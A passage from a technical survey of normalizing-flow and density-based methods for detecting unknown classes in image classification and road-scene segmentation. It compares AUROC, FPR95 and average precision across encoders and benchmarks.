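similarity(i, j) = exp( [p(z_i | N_i) × p(z_j | N_i)]^1.5 )

This is high when both outputs are likely under the Gaussian of image i. The contrastive loss for image i is then

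average over images j of the same class of −log [ similarity(i, j) ÷ (sum of similarity(i, k) over all other images k in the batch) ]

Suppose a batch contains only two other images, one from the same class as image i and one from a different class. If their similarities to image i are 2 and 1, the contrastive loss is −log(2/3), or 0.41. If the similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. Lowering the loss therefore pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The total loss is the contrastive loss plus 0.07 times the usual density loss.

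After training, Aathreya and Canavan average the means and spreads within each class, which gives one Gaussian per class. The score of a new image is the highest density of its output z under any of these Gaussians. It measures how well the image fits a class in the space the flow has learned. It is not the density of the embedding, because it leaves out the flow's volume factor.

The table gives AUROCs in per cent. The figures for far unknowns are averages over six sets, including SVHN, Textures and LSUN. The embeddings have 512 dimensions for the ResNet-18 and 128 for the Wide ResNet.

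| Known classes and encoder | Unknown images | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep Residual Flow | FlowCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Far | 90.7 | 92.3 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 86.5 | 63.9 | 76.4 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Far | 91.5 | 92.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 86.5 | 65.4 | 53.4 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 79.3 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
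| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 42.5 | 58.3 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Far | 65.3 | 74.0 | 88.6 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 72.9 | 43.0 | 59.2 | 67.0 |

On the ResNet-18, FlowCon has the highest AUROC in every row, and its lead is largest when CIFAR-100 is the unknown set. On the Wide ResNet, it falls below plain softmax for both kinds of near unknown. Aathreya and Canavan attribute this to the Wide ResNet's smaller embeddings, because coupling flows have tended to work better in higher dimensions.

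The Mahalanobis score looks unusually weak in these results. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, it does worse than guessing, whereas Ren and colleagues obtained 74.9% with it on the same pair using a different network. Aathreya and Canavan tuned the Mahalanobis score and Deep Residual Flow on unknown images, and settings that work for far unknowns may not work for near ones.

FlowCon also depends heavily on the weight of the density loss. With the Wide ResNet, and with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, AUROC on far unknowns was 75.6% at a weight of 0.05, 83.6% at 0.07 and 75.8% at 0.3. Someone without unknown images to test on could easily choose a worse weight.

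The class Gaussians can also label images. With the ResNet-18, their accuracy was 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.3% and 75.8% for the original classifier. With the Wide ResNet, they were slightly more accurate than the original classifier.

A single flow can also model the density of every class if it receives the class as an input. *Vision normalizing flows for the probability-informed detection of banana diseases* does this with field photographs. It takes 1,152-dimensional embeddings from a frozen DINOv3, a large encoder pretrained without labels, and attaches eight numbers to each one to encode the disease class.

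### One epoch and no labels

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, use a much simpler method. They divide each embedding by its length, then train a ten-block Glow on the results without class labels for only one pass through the training images. They treat an image as unknown if its embedding has a low density under the flow.

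With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the flow's AUROC was 99.4% on random noise and 96.1% on SVHN, compared with 90.9% and 88.6% for softmax. On CIFAR-100 the flow scored 85.9%, the same as softmax and below the energy score's 88.4%. The energy score is the log of the sum of exp(logit) over all classes, so it retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

FlowCon reached 94.0% on CIFAR-100 with another ResNet-18. Softmax did about equally well on the two encoders, which suggests that the encoders are comparable and that class labels help a flow detect near unknowns. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, including how long they were trained.

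The ImageNet results vary far more. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T transformer. ReAct clips the largest activations in an embedding before computing the energy score. SUN and Places contain photographs of scenes, with those that show ImageNet classes removed.

| Encoder | Score | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 80.5 | 88.4 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
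| ResNet-50 | Energy | 86.8 | 90.6 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 90.4 | 96.4 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Flow, original lengths | 87.0 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Flow, normalised | 98.2 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| Swin-T | Softmax | 81.7 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Swin-T | Energy | 78.1 | 85.1 | 73.3 | 70.6 |
| Swin-T | ReAct | 85.5 | 90.0 | 81.5 | 79.3 |
| Swin-T | Flow, original lengths | 87.9 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
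| Swin-T | Flow, normalised | 92.9 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

With the ResNet-50, the normalised flow beats ReAct by nearly 8 points on Textures but trails it by almost 15 on iNaturalist. It also does worse than plain softmax on three of the four sets. Cook and colleagues conclude that the method is best at detecting far unknowns. This only partly explains the results, because the plants in iNaturalist are not similar to most ImageNet classes either.

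All the competing scores in these comparisons come from the classifier's logits, and Cook and colleagues' main tables include no Gaussian or nearest-neighbour score. The Textures result is therefore good evidence for using the density of normalised embeddings on that dataset, but a simpler density model might have done just as well.

### Why the length of an embedding matters

Cook and colleagues explain the benefit of normalisation by splitting an embedding z into its length ‖z‖ and its direction ẑ. Ignoring a constant for each class, the final layer with weights W computes

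logits = W z = ‖z‖ × (W ẑ)

An embedding's direction determines how well the image matches each class, and its length multiplies all the logits, so a longer embedding gives a more confident prediction. Doubling the length of an embedding with logits of 5, 1 and 0 gives 10, 2 and 0, which raises the top softmax probability from 97.6% to 99.96%. A very clear picture of a cat can have an unusually long embedding, and a flow trained on embeddings with their original lengths may therefore give it a low density.

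With CIFAR-10 as the known data, normalisation raised AUROC from 85.6% to 96.5% on SVHN and from 57.7% to 85.9% on CIFAR-100. After normalisation, known images with a higher density were also more likely to have the correct label. There was no such correlation for the flow trained on the original lengths.

How much normalisation helps depends on the encoder, as it did for Mahalanobis++. It added 32 points on iNaturalist with the ResNet-50 but only 3 with the Swin-T, and it slightly lowered the Swin-T's results on SUN and Places. *COMBOOD* (2026) also divides its embeddings by their length, although it does not rely on a flow.

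### Why longer training can make detection worse

The flow's AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.1% after one epoch on CIFAR-10 to 84.4% after 1,000 epochs. The densities of known and unknown images both rose during training, but the gap between them narrowed.

Cook and colleagues attribute part of the decline to overfitting. As the flow fits the training images increasingly closely, new images of known classes get lower densities than the training images and overlap more with unknown images. But AUROC began to fall long before the density of held-out known images did, so ordinary early stopping, which waits for that density to peak, would stop too late. Cook and colleagues argue that detection needs only a difference in density between known and unknown images, which can appear well before the flow models the known images accurately.

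Normalising the embeddings to length 1 may contribute to the shared rise in density. The normalised embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. Because this surface has no volume, a flow can raise their density without limit by concentrating probability ever closer to it. Embeddings of unknown classes lie on the same surface, so their density rises too. This would explain why both densities rise, but not why the gap between them narrows.

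The best stopping point varied with the unknown dataset, the flow and the encoder, so nobody can find it from known images alone. Cook and colleagues used one epoch throughout to keep their comparisons consistent. But an epoch is 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 million on ImageNet, so one epoch is much more training on ImageNet.

Not every flow gets worse with training. The AUROC of Zisselman and Tamar's flow rose steadily from its Gaussian starting point, and Aathreya and Canavan trained FlowCon for 700 epochs.

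### Which encoders suit a flow

Cook and colleagues also trained a flow on each of 80 ImageNet classifiers and measured two properties of the embeddings. Tolerance is the average cosine similarity between images of the same class, so it is high when classes form tight clusters. Uniformity measures how widely the embeddings spread over the sphere:

uniformity = −log( average over pairs of exp(−2 × squared distance) )

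It is 0 if all the embeddings coincide and 4 if every pair is at right angles.

AUROC on Textures had a correlation of 0.72 with tolerance and −0.68 with uniformity. Tight classes that occupy little of the sphere are easier for a flow to model and leave more empty space for unknown images. Tolerance accounts for about half of the variation in AUROC between encoders (0.72² = 0.52). Textures was the only unknown set in this analysis, so the pattern may not hold for unknown classes that resemble known ones.

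Uniformity also correlated with accuracy on the known classes (0.50), while tolerance had almost no correlation with it. Choosing the most accurate encoder therefore tends to favour widely spread embeddings, which suit the flow less well. In principle an encoder could combine tight classes with a wide spread, and Cook and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that achieve both.

*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) found a similar conflict in recognising applications from encrypted network traffic. Its detector rejected inputs that were far from the known classes in a frozen embedding. It was worse at detecting unknown applications when the known classes were farther apart relative to the spread within each class, with a correlation of −0.88. When known classes cover more of the embedding sphere, an unknown input is more likely to be near one of them.

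The encoder can matter more than the choice of score. *Open Horizons* (2025) applied four simple scores to three frozen image encoders. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 48.1% with a ResNet-50 and 87.7% with CLIP. With CLIP, the AUROCs of all four scores were within 4 points of one another.

### Medical scans

Since 2025, researchers have applied flows on frozen encoders mainly to specialised tasks. *Multi-Flow* (2025), for example, uses one for industrial inspection. The most detailed results come from medicine. In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues joined features from five stages of a frozen ResNet-18, normalised their length and trained a small RealNVP on them.

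In the first test, the known images were CT slices of 11 abdominal organs, seen along the axis of the body. The flow reached an overall AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 88.1% for the best of ten other methods and 64.7% for the Mahalanobis score. It detected every image of skin, blood cells, retinas and tissue samples, and reached about 98% or more on chest X-rays. Its lowest scores were 78.2% and 85.8%, on slices of the abdomen taken from other angles. Those slices show familiar organs, so accepting them as known is not necessarily a mistake in open-set recognition.

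The second test used brain MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of tumour. The flow reached 84.6%, compared with 80.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Lotfi and colleagues do not report a Mahalanobis score on the same normalised features from five stages, so the flow may not account for all of the improvement in either test.

Training for 100 epochs instead of 10 raised AUROC from 88.4% to 93.8% on the CT slices and from 83.0% to 84.6% on the brain scans. This seems to contradict Cook and colleagues, but Lotfi and colleagues kept whichever version of the flow best detected a validation set of unknown images, such as breast ultrasound scans. A longer run gave them more versions to choose from, and they could avoid those that had trained for too long. The brain dataset also has only 274 training scans, so the flow sees fewer images in 100 epochs (27,400) than it would in one epoch of CIFAR-10.

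In the brain-scan experiments, AUROC varied greatly with the kind of change. It was 100% for scans of other organs, and averaged 94.4% for other types of brain scan and 68.4% for brains with a different diagnosis, the change closest to an unknown class in ordinary medical use. In this last group, AUROC was lowest for stroke patients, at 59.0%, and was 62.7% for healthy brains. Features from the encoder's last two stages worked better for new diagnoses than features from all five, but all five gave the best overall result.

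## Do flows beat simpler density models on the same embeddings?

The main comparisons by Cook and colleagues include no density model simpler than a flow. A fair test gives every density model the same embeddings, as Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) did for nine ImageNet encoders in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. Their own density model is a diffusion model used as a continuous flow.

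### Density from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ding and colleagues add Gaussian noise of varying strength to the embeddings of known images. At each noise level, a network learns s(z, t), the direction in which the log density of the noisy embeddings rises fastest. Time t runs from 0, a clean embedding, to 1, almost pure noise. The network then gives every point a velocity:

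velocity(z, t) = f(z, t) − ½ g(t)² × s(z, t)

The fixed functions f and g describe how the noising process shrinks an embedding and how much noise it adds. Following this velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 carries an embedding to a point in a Gaussian without any randomness. This movement, the probability flow, is invertible, so the density follows as it does for any continuous flow:

log p(z) = log density of the end point + expansion added up along the path

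The rate of expansion is the sum of the diagonal entries of J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the velocity. Computing this sum exactly for 768 coordinates takes 768 derivatives at every step, so Ding and colleagues estimate it by drawing a random vector v and computing vᵀJv, which equals the sum on average. For example, the diagonal entries of a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) sum to 4. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 6 and 2, which average 4. The estimate adds a small random error to each density.

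Unlike most flows, this network does not maximise likelihood in training but minimises its error in removing noise.

The basic version needs no class labels. A class-conditional version gives the network the classifier's predicted class c, both in training and in use, and scores an image by log p(z | c). It rejects an image whose embedding is unusual for the predicted class.

Once the embeddings are stored, training the flow takes about 12 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, and the trained model scores 1,500 embeddings per second. Compute is therefore not a serious objection to using a flow, although fitting a Mahalanobis score takes even less.

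### Six supervised encoders

The table gives AUROC in per cent with ImageNet as the known data, averaged over three far sets (Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O) and one near set (ImageNet-O). ViM, one of the competing scores, measures how much of an embedding lies in the directions where known embeddings vary least, and gives the classifier an extra logit for "unknown" based on this measure.

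| Encoder | Dimensions | Diffusion, no labels | Diffusion, class-conditional | ViM | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 95.18 | 96.35 | 96.23 | 96.02 | 92.51 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 91.58 | 91.97 | 94.11 | 92.16 | 92.16 |
| DeiT | 768 | 82.93 | 83.79 | 85.25 | 85.03 | 85.53 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 82.01 | 83.35 | 87.81 | 86.07 | 87.80 |
| ResNet50d | 2,048 | 83.22 | 84.12 | 89.22 | 88.33 | 89.70 |
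| BiT | 2,048 | 81.72 | 82.83 | 90.91 | 86.62 | 85.16 |
| Average | | 86.1 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The class-conditional model leads on the ViT by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Its advantage on that encoder is clearer for the near set, where it wrongly accepted 32.8% of unknown images at the usual threshold, against 36.8% for ViM and 37.0% for Mahalanobis. On the other five encoders it does worse than all three simpler scores. Ding and colleagues say likelihood performs on par with the best methods, which is fair for the ViT but overstates the result on the ResNet50d, where it trails nearest neighbours by more than five points.

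They suggest that embeddings from convolutional networks (the last three rows) are harder to model because they have more dimensions and an asymmetrical shape, and that a larger diffusion network might help. This may be part of the explanation, but the diffusion model also trails on embeddings from the DeiT, which has the same architecture and number of dimensions as the ViT.

The comparison also omits the normalised Mahalanobis score. On one ViT-B/16 tested by Müller and Hein, normalising embedding lengths cut the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 30.9% to 27.5%, compared with 29.0% for ViM. In the ViT row above, the class-conditional model's average FPR95 is 2.4 points below the plain Mahalanobis score's, so normalisation might have closed that gap, although the two papers used different unknown images.

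### Encoders trained without labels

Class labels are often unavailable in medicine because an expert has to assign them, so Ding and colleagues also tested encoders trained on images alone. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, while DINO and DINOv2 learn to produce similar embeddings for different views of the same image. For tumour detection, the known class is microscope images of healthy tissue, and the unknown class is microscope images of tissue containing a tumour. Two of the encoders, Pathology-SSL and Uni, were trained on microscope images of tissue.

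The third score in the table, Residual, is ViM without the logits.

| Known images | Encoder | Diffusion | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MAE | 63.76 | 66.56 | 65.48 |
| ImageNet | DINO | 87.18 | 87.31 | 90.02 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 93.16 | 93.10 | 92.19 |
| Healthy tissue | DINO | 61.29 | 60.77 | 61.14 |
| Healthy tissue | Pathology-SSL | 81.49 | 85.28 | 75.78 |
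| Healthy tissue | Uni | 89.38 | 88.36 | 89.05 |

With DINOv2, diffusion and nearest neighbours have almost the same AUROC, and nearest neighbours have the lower FPR95 (30.5% against 32.2%). Replacing MAE with DINOv2 adds 29 points to the diffusion model's AUROC. On tissue, replacing DINO with Uni adds 28 points, while the three scores on Uni differ by about a point. Even the best combination would be a poor safeguard in a clinic, since it misses 45% of tumour images at the threshold that accepts 95% of healthy ones.

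The diffusion model does have a practical advantage because it used the same settings for every encoder. Nearest neighbours need a value of k, which Ding and colleagues picked from ten candidates. Residual needs a number of directions, and a number borrowed from another encoder worked badly on Pathology-SSL.

The encoder matters just as much in larger comparisons. On the best of Müller and Hein's 44 encoders, an EVA-02 transformer, the plain softmax score had an average FPR95 of 27.0%. The normalised Mahalanobis score did worse than that on 32 of the 44. Someone with a weak encoder would therefore often gain more from replacing it than from improving the density model. Part of that gain may not be real, however, because larger pretraining sets are more likely to include the supposedly unknown classes.

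More training on the known classes isn't a reliable substitute for a better encoder. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 29.3% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures for nearest neighbours on a frozen DINOv2. SigCLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, had a higher (worse) average of 54.2% with the best of four scores. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sets.

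### Road scenes, where a flow sometimes wins clearly

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary flow, RealNVP, with a Gaussian mixture and simpler scores. The known images are street scenes from German cities. The unknown images contain unfamiliar objects, either real road hazards or synthetic objects that a generative model painted into known scenes. Each embedding describes a whole scene. The table gives AUROC in per cent for one version of each encoder, and "similarity" is the average cosine similarity to the training images.

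| Encoder | Real: similarity | Real: mixture | Real: flow | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: mixture | Synthetic: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94 | 94 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| DINO | 81 | 87 | 82 | 82 | 86 | 88 |
| DINOv2 | 90 | 86 | 83 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Grounding DINO | 88 | 91 | 95 | 60 | 76 | 99 |

Keser and colleagues report results for two versions of each encoder, eight in all. On real hazards, the flow beat the mixture on three of the eight, tied on one and lost on four. On synthetic objects, it beat the mixture on six, tied on one and lost on one.

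The best result on each test came from a flow on Grounding DINO, an encoder from a system that finds objects matching a text description. Keser and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's Swin architecture, which they think captures relationships that simpler models cannot describe. A flow on a Swin encoder trained only on ImageNet scored lower, with 86% on real hazards and 91% on synthetic objects, so training matters too.

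On Grounding DINO, the flow beats the mixture by 23 points for synthetic objects but only 4 for real ones. This may be because painting an object into a photograph leaves traces that the flow responds to as well as the object. The result on real hazards is better evidence that flows can help, though the gain there depends on the encoder.

The flow on Grounding DINO was also more sensitive to weather. It accepted 36% of scenes with light artificial fog, while the mixture accepted 79%. Keser and colleagues count this sensitivity as a success, but in open-set recognition it would mean more false rejections.

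### Does a better fit improve detection?

If images of unknown classes fall where the true density is low, a more accurate density model should detect them better. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 embeddings, choosing each model's number of layers, learning rate and training length at random. As expected, the models that gave held-out images of known classes a higher likelihood were better at detecting images of unknown classes.

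Cook and colleagues found the opposite within a single training run. Their flow's likelihood for held-out known images kept rising after its AUROC had begun to fall. They also compared three types of flow, with CIFAR-10 as the known data:

| Flow | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 92.1 | 86.3 |
| Glow | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| Residual flow | 96.9 | 80.3 |

Residual flows generally model density best of the three and RealNVP worst, but on CIFAR-100 the order is reversed. This is weaker evidence than the training run because Cook and colleagues rely on the flows' general reputation and do not report the likelihood each flow reached on these embeddings.

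The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Fit improved but detection got worse | Fit and detection improved together |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | CIFAR-10, 50,000 for training | ImageNet, 1.28 million for training |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 trained on the known classes | DINOv2, trained without labels on 142 million images |
| Embedding length | Normalised to 1 | No normalisation described |
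| Density model | Glow | Diffusion model |
| Training objective | Likelihood | Removing noise |
| Models compared | One model at successive stages | Separate models with random settings |

The last row may explain much of the conflict. Randomly chosen settings will include some that barely train, and those models both fit and detect badly. A handful of them could produce a strong overall trend even if fit made no difference among the good models. The training run instead follows a flow well past its best point. Both results could therefore come from the same curve, on which detection first improves with fit and later declines.

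Normalisation is another possible explanation. Normalised embeddings lie on a sphere, and a flow's measured fit improves as it concentrates probability near that sphere, even if it learns no more about where on the sphere the known classes lie. A diffusion model might be less prone to this if its training puts little weight on the finest details of the density.

Dataset size probably matters too, since a model trained on the same embedding many times can memorise it. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because detection with the Glow often peaked after a few epochs, while Ding and colleagues trained for 200 in their main experiments.

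An experiment could separate these causes by training both a Glow and a diffusion model on both sets of embeddings, with and without normalisation, but nobody appears to have run one. It would save each model at regular intervals during training and record the likelihood of held-out known images alongside AUROC on near and far unknowns. Likelihoods are comparable only between models of the same embeddings, so the analysis would have to look for a trend within each combination of model and embeddings. If detection declined for the Glow but not for the diffusion model on identical embeddings, the model or its training objective would be responsible. If it declined for both, but only on normalised embeddings, the restriction to a sphere would be the likely cause.

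Likelihood on held-out images of known classes can show that a model has failed to train, but it may not show which well-trained model is best at detecting unknown classes.

### Which scores lead now

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark that runs many detectors on the same encoders and data. Its ImageNet test uses two near sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, and three far ones, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results for a ViT-B/16 with 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. The table averages these results over the five sets.

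| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 88.7 | 39.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 88.5 | 40.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 87.6 | 43.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.2 | 44.4 |
| ViM | 86.5 | 47.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.1 | 47.4 |
| OpenMax | 83.0 | 68.8 |
| Softmax | 81.0 | 63.8 |

The sparse autoencoder is Oh and colleagues' own method. It rewrites each embedding as 7,680 numbers, at most 128 of them nonzero, and checks whether their pattern matches the average pattern of the predicted class. It has the lowest FPR95 in their main comparison, but that comparison leaves out the two normalised Mahalanobis scores, which they tested separately with their own code.

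None of the leading methods does well on SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. The top two and the sparse autoencoder all accept between 82% and 84% of its images as known.

The ranking is similar across encoders. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the normalised Mahalanobis score was best on 30 of 44 encoders, and its relative version was best on another six. The normalised Mahalanobis score also had the lowest average FPR95 on CIFAR-100, at 44.1% over eight encoders, compared with 50.9% for nearest neighbours and 51.3% for ViM. Oh and colleagues found ViM best on CIFAR-100 with a fine-tuned ViT, but their test did not include the normalised scores.

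*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a Gaussian score, the Mahalanobis score without class labels, to frozen embeddings from all three generations of DINO.

Neither the OpenOOD results nor the 44-encoder comparison includes a flow, so they don't show how flows compare with the current leaders. A rough comparison is possible on the Swin-T encoder, which both Cook and colleagues and Oh and colleagues tested. Their softmax results on iNaturalist agree to within 0.1 points, so they probably used the same encoder and images. Their results on Textures differ by 1.6 points, so their versions of that dataset may not match exactly. The flow's figures below come from Cook and colleagues, and the rest come from Oh and colleagues.

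| Score on Swin-T | AUROC on Textures | AUROC on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, normalised | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| ViM | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 93.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 88.9 |

On Textures, the flow matches ViM and is about three points ahead of the Mahalanobis score, which here uses embeddings at their original length. On iNaturalist, the flow beats nearest neighbours but trails the other three methods.

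## How are flows used to find unknown objects inside an image?

The detectors described so far accept or reject a whole image. When a self-driving car meets a box on the road, its vision system needs a decision for each pixel, because the box may fill a tiny part of the camera image and the car still has to recognise the lanes, vehicles and people around it. A semantic segmentation network computes an embedding and logits for every pixel and labels each one as road, car, sky or another known class. Softmax always picks a known class here too, so the network also labels the box's pixels as something known, such as road or car.

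Researchers use flows to generate artificial unknown objects for the segmentation network to train on, or to help score the pixels of a new image.

### Road scenes and average precision

Most of these networks learn from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 19 labelled classes. The usual tests add objects from outside those classes.

| Test set | Unknown objects |
|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | real boxes, toys and other small objects on the road |
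| Fishyscapes Static | objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan AnomalyTrack | large objects in real photographs, such as a leopard on a dirt road |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan ObstacleTrack | small real obstacles on many kinds of road surface, some at dusk |
| StreetHazards | objects such as a helicopter, inserted into simulated streets |

Only about 0.2% of the pixels in Fishyscapes Lost & Found belong to unknown objects, which makes AUROC misleading. Suppose an image has a million pixels, 2,000 of them unknown, and a detector flags 1,900 of these along with 1% of the known pixels. Its AUROC would be around 97%, but it would flag 9,980 known pixels, so only 16% of the pixels it flags would be unknown.

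Average precision (AP) reflects this problem. It ranks all pixels from most to least suspicious. For each unknown pixel, it computes the share of pixels ranked at or above it that are unknown, then averages these shares. If the only two unknown pixels rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and AP is 83%. A random ranking has an AP about equal to the share of all pixels that are unknown.

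Papers on road scenes also report FPR95, but they reverse the definition used in earlier sections. Here it is the share of known pixels flagged as unknown when the threshold catches 95% of unknown pixels. Calling it the "false-alarm rate" avoids confusion. The standard measure for known classes is mean intersection over union (mIoU). It divides each class's correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that belong to the class or receive its label, then averages over classes.

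### Painting unknown patches into training scenes

A segmentation network can learn to recognise unfamiliar objects if its training scenes contain some. In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) took such objects from ImageNet. Networks trained on whole street scenes and whole ImageNet pictures did poorly on scenes containing both known and unknown objects, so the researchers pasted small ImageNet patches into the street scenes. However, ImageNet may contain the same kinds of objects as the test images, which would inflate the results.

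*Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić, 2020) replaced the ImageNet patches with patches generated by a flow. Each training step works as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise and run the flow backwards, which turns the noise into a patch of image.
2. Paste the patch at a random place in a training scene, and keep the real patch that it covers.
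3. Train the segmentation network to label the real pixels correctly and to give every class the same probability in the pasted ones.
4. Train the flow to give the covered patch a high density, and to generate patches that leave the segmentation network uncertain.

The joint loss for one scene is

loss = − (sum over real pixels of log P(correct class)) + λ × (sum over pasted pixels of D(U, P)) − log p(covered patch)

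P is the softmax output, U gives every class equal probability, and D measures how far P is from U. The density p is computed with the flow's change-of-variables formula. The middle term trains both networks, because its gradient passes through the segmentation network back to the flow.

The last two terms pull the flow in opposite directions. The density term makes the flow's patches resemble known scenes, and the uncertainty term penalises patches that the segmentation network labels confidently. The flow can satisfy both by generating patches near the edge of the known data. The network learns more about where the known classes end from these patches than from outlandish ones, which are easy to tell apart from known data. Grcić and colleagues hope the patches will surround the known data, so that a real unknown object is closer to them than to any known class.

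A flow trained on raw pixels can give images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. That failure does less harm here because the system never uses the flow's density as a score and can discard the flow after training.

In the 2020 experiments, the patches alone helped only modestly. With the highest softmax probability as the score, they raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 3.9% to 6.8%, while patches of plain noise raised it to 4.9%. The mIoU on Cityscapes fell from 72.1% to 71.5%. AP reached 16.5% when Grcić and colleagues also divided the logits by 10 before softmax, but they don't report the effect of this scaling on the network without patches, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the flow.

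### A gentler penalty

The flow sometimes generates a patch containing something that looks exactly like road. The network is then correctly confident, but the loss penalises it for this. The 2020 system used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, which has no upper limit. With two classes, the divergence is 2.8 when the network is 99.9% confident and 6.2 when it is 99.9999% confident. A few such pixels can therefore make the network uncertain about real roads and cause false alarms.

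*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.22 for two classes. Its method, NFlowJS, also scores new images with this divergence, treating a pixel as suspicious if its class probabilities are nearly equal. Together, the two changes raised AP from 57.5% to 63.3% and cut the false-alarm rate from 29.0% to 19.8% on validation images from AnomalyTrack.

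The choice of generator also mattered. On the same images, AP was 61.4% with patches from a flow and 56.1% with patches from a generative adversarial network. The gap was wider on small obstacles, at 94.9% against 80.8%. Grcić and colleagues argue that a flow has to give some density to every kind of known patch, while an adversarial network can fool its discriminator by generating only a few kinds.

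Whether generated patches can replace real ones depends on the images. The flow's patches look like pieces of road, sky, cars and buildings, and are much less varied than a collection of real photographs. On street scenes with pasted animals, NFlowJS had an AP of 30.2%, against 34.9% for a network trained with real patches. On aerial photographs with boats and harbours as the unknown classes, the generated patches did better, at 44.1% against 38.4%. The real patches there came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes photographed from the ground, which is a poor match for aerial images.

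### A small flow on a frozen network's scores

A flow can also act as the detector, most directly by being fitted to the pixel embeddings of a trained segmentation network. Fishyscapes did this and reached an AP of 62.1% on Fishyscapes Static but only 4.3% on Lost & Found. The embeddings have a lower resolution than the image, which probably makes small objects hard to detect.

Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023), in *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, fit a much smaller flow to the scores of a frozen network. Their detector, FlowEneDet, computes two numbers per pixel from the energy score of that pixel's logits. Four or eight coupling layers then transform these numbers using a 7 by 7 window, so the result for each pixel also depends on its neighbours. One version also gives the flow a 32-number summary of each pixel's embedding.

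FlowEneDet is designed to detect the network's ordinary mistakes as well as unknown objects. It divides the training pixels into those the network labelled correctly and those that it mislabelled or that belong to none of the 19 classes. The flow models both groups, and its score is the probability that a pixel belongs to the second. Training maximises the probability of each pixel's true group, which is the same as minimising a classifier's cross-entropy. FlowEneDet is therefore closer to a classifier with a flow inside it than to the density models of the earlier sections, which are trained only on known examples.

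The segmentation network stays frozen, so its mIoU on Cityscapes remains 81.1%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the version with embeddings reached an AP of 50.2%, but this required averaging over three image sizes, which cut the speed from 3.6 to 0.9 images per second. On the validation images, averaging raised AP from 42.2% to 56.1%. On Fishyscapes Static, the version without embeddings did better, and Gudovskiy and colleagues suspect that their simple way of summarising the embeddings was the cause.

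Flagging mistakes is most useful in bad conditions. With artificial snow on the images, the network's mIoU fell to 35.8%. Gudovskiy and colleagues then counted flagged pixels as an extra class instead of as their original label, which raised mIoU to 51.5% with FlowEneDet and 45.6% with a threshold on the energy score alone. Flagging a car pixel mislabelled as truck can raise mIoU because the error then counts only against car instead of against both classes.

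### Two signals that fail on different pixels

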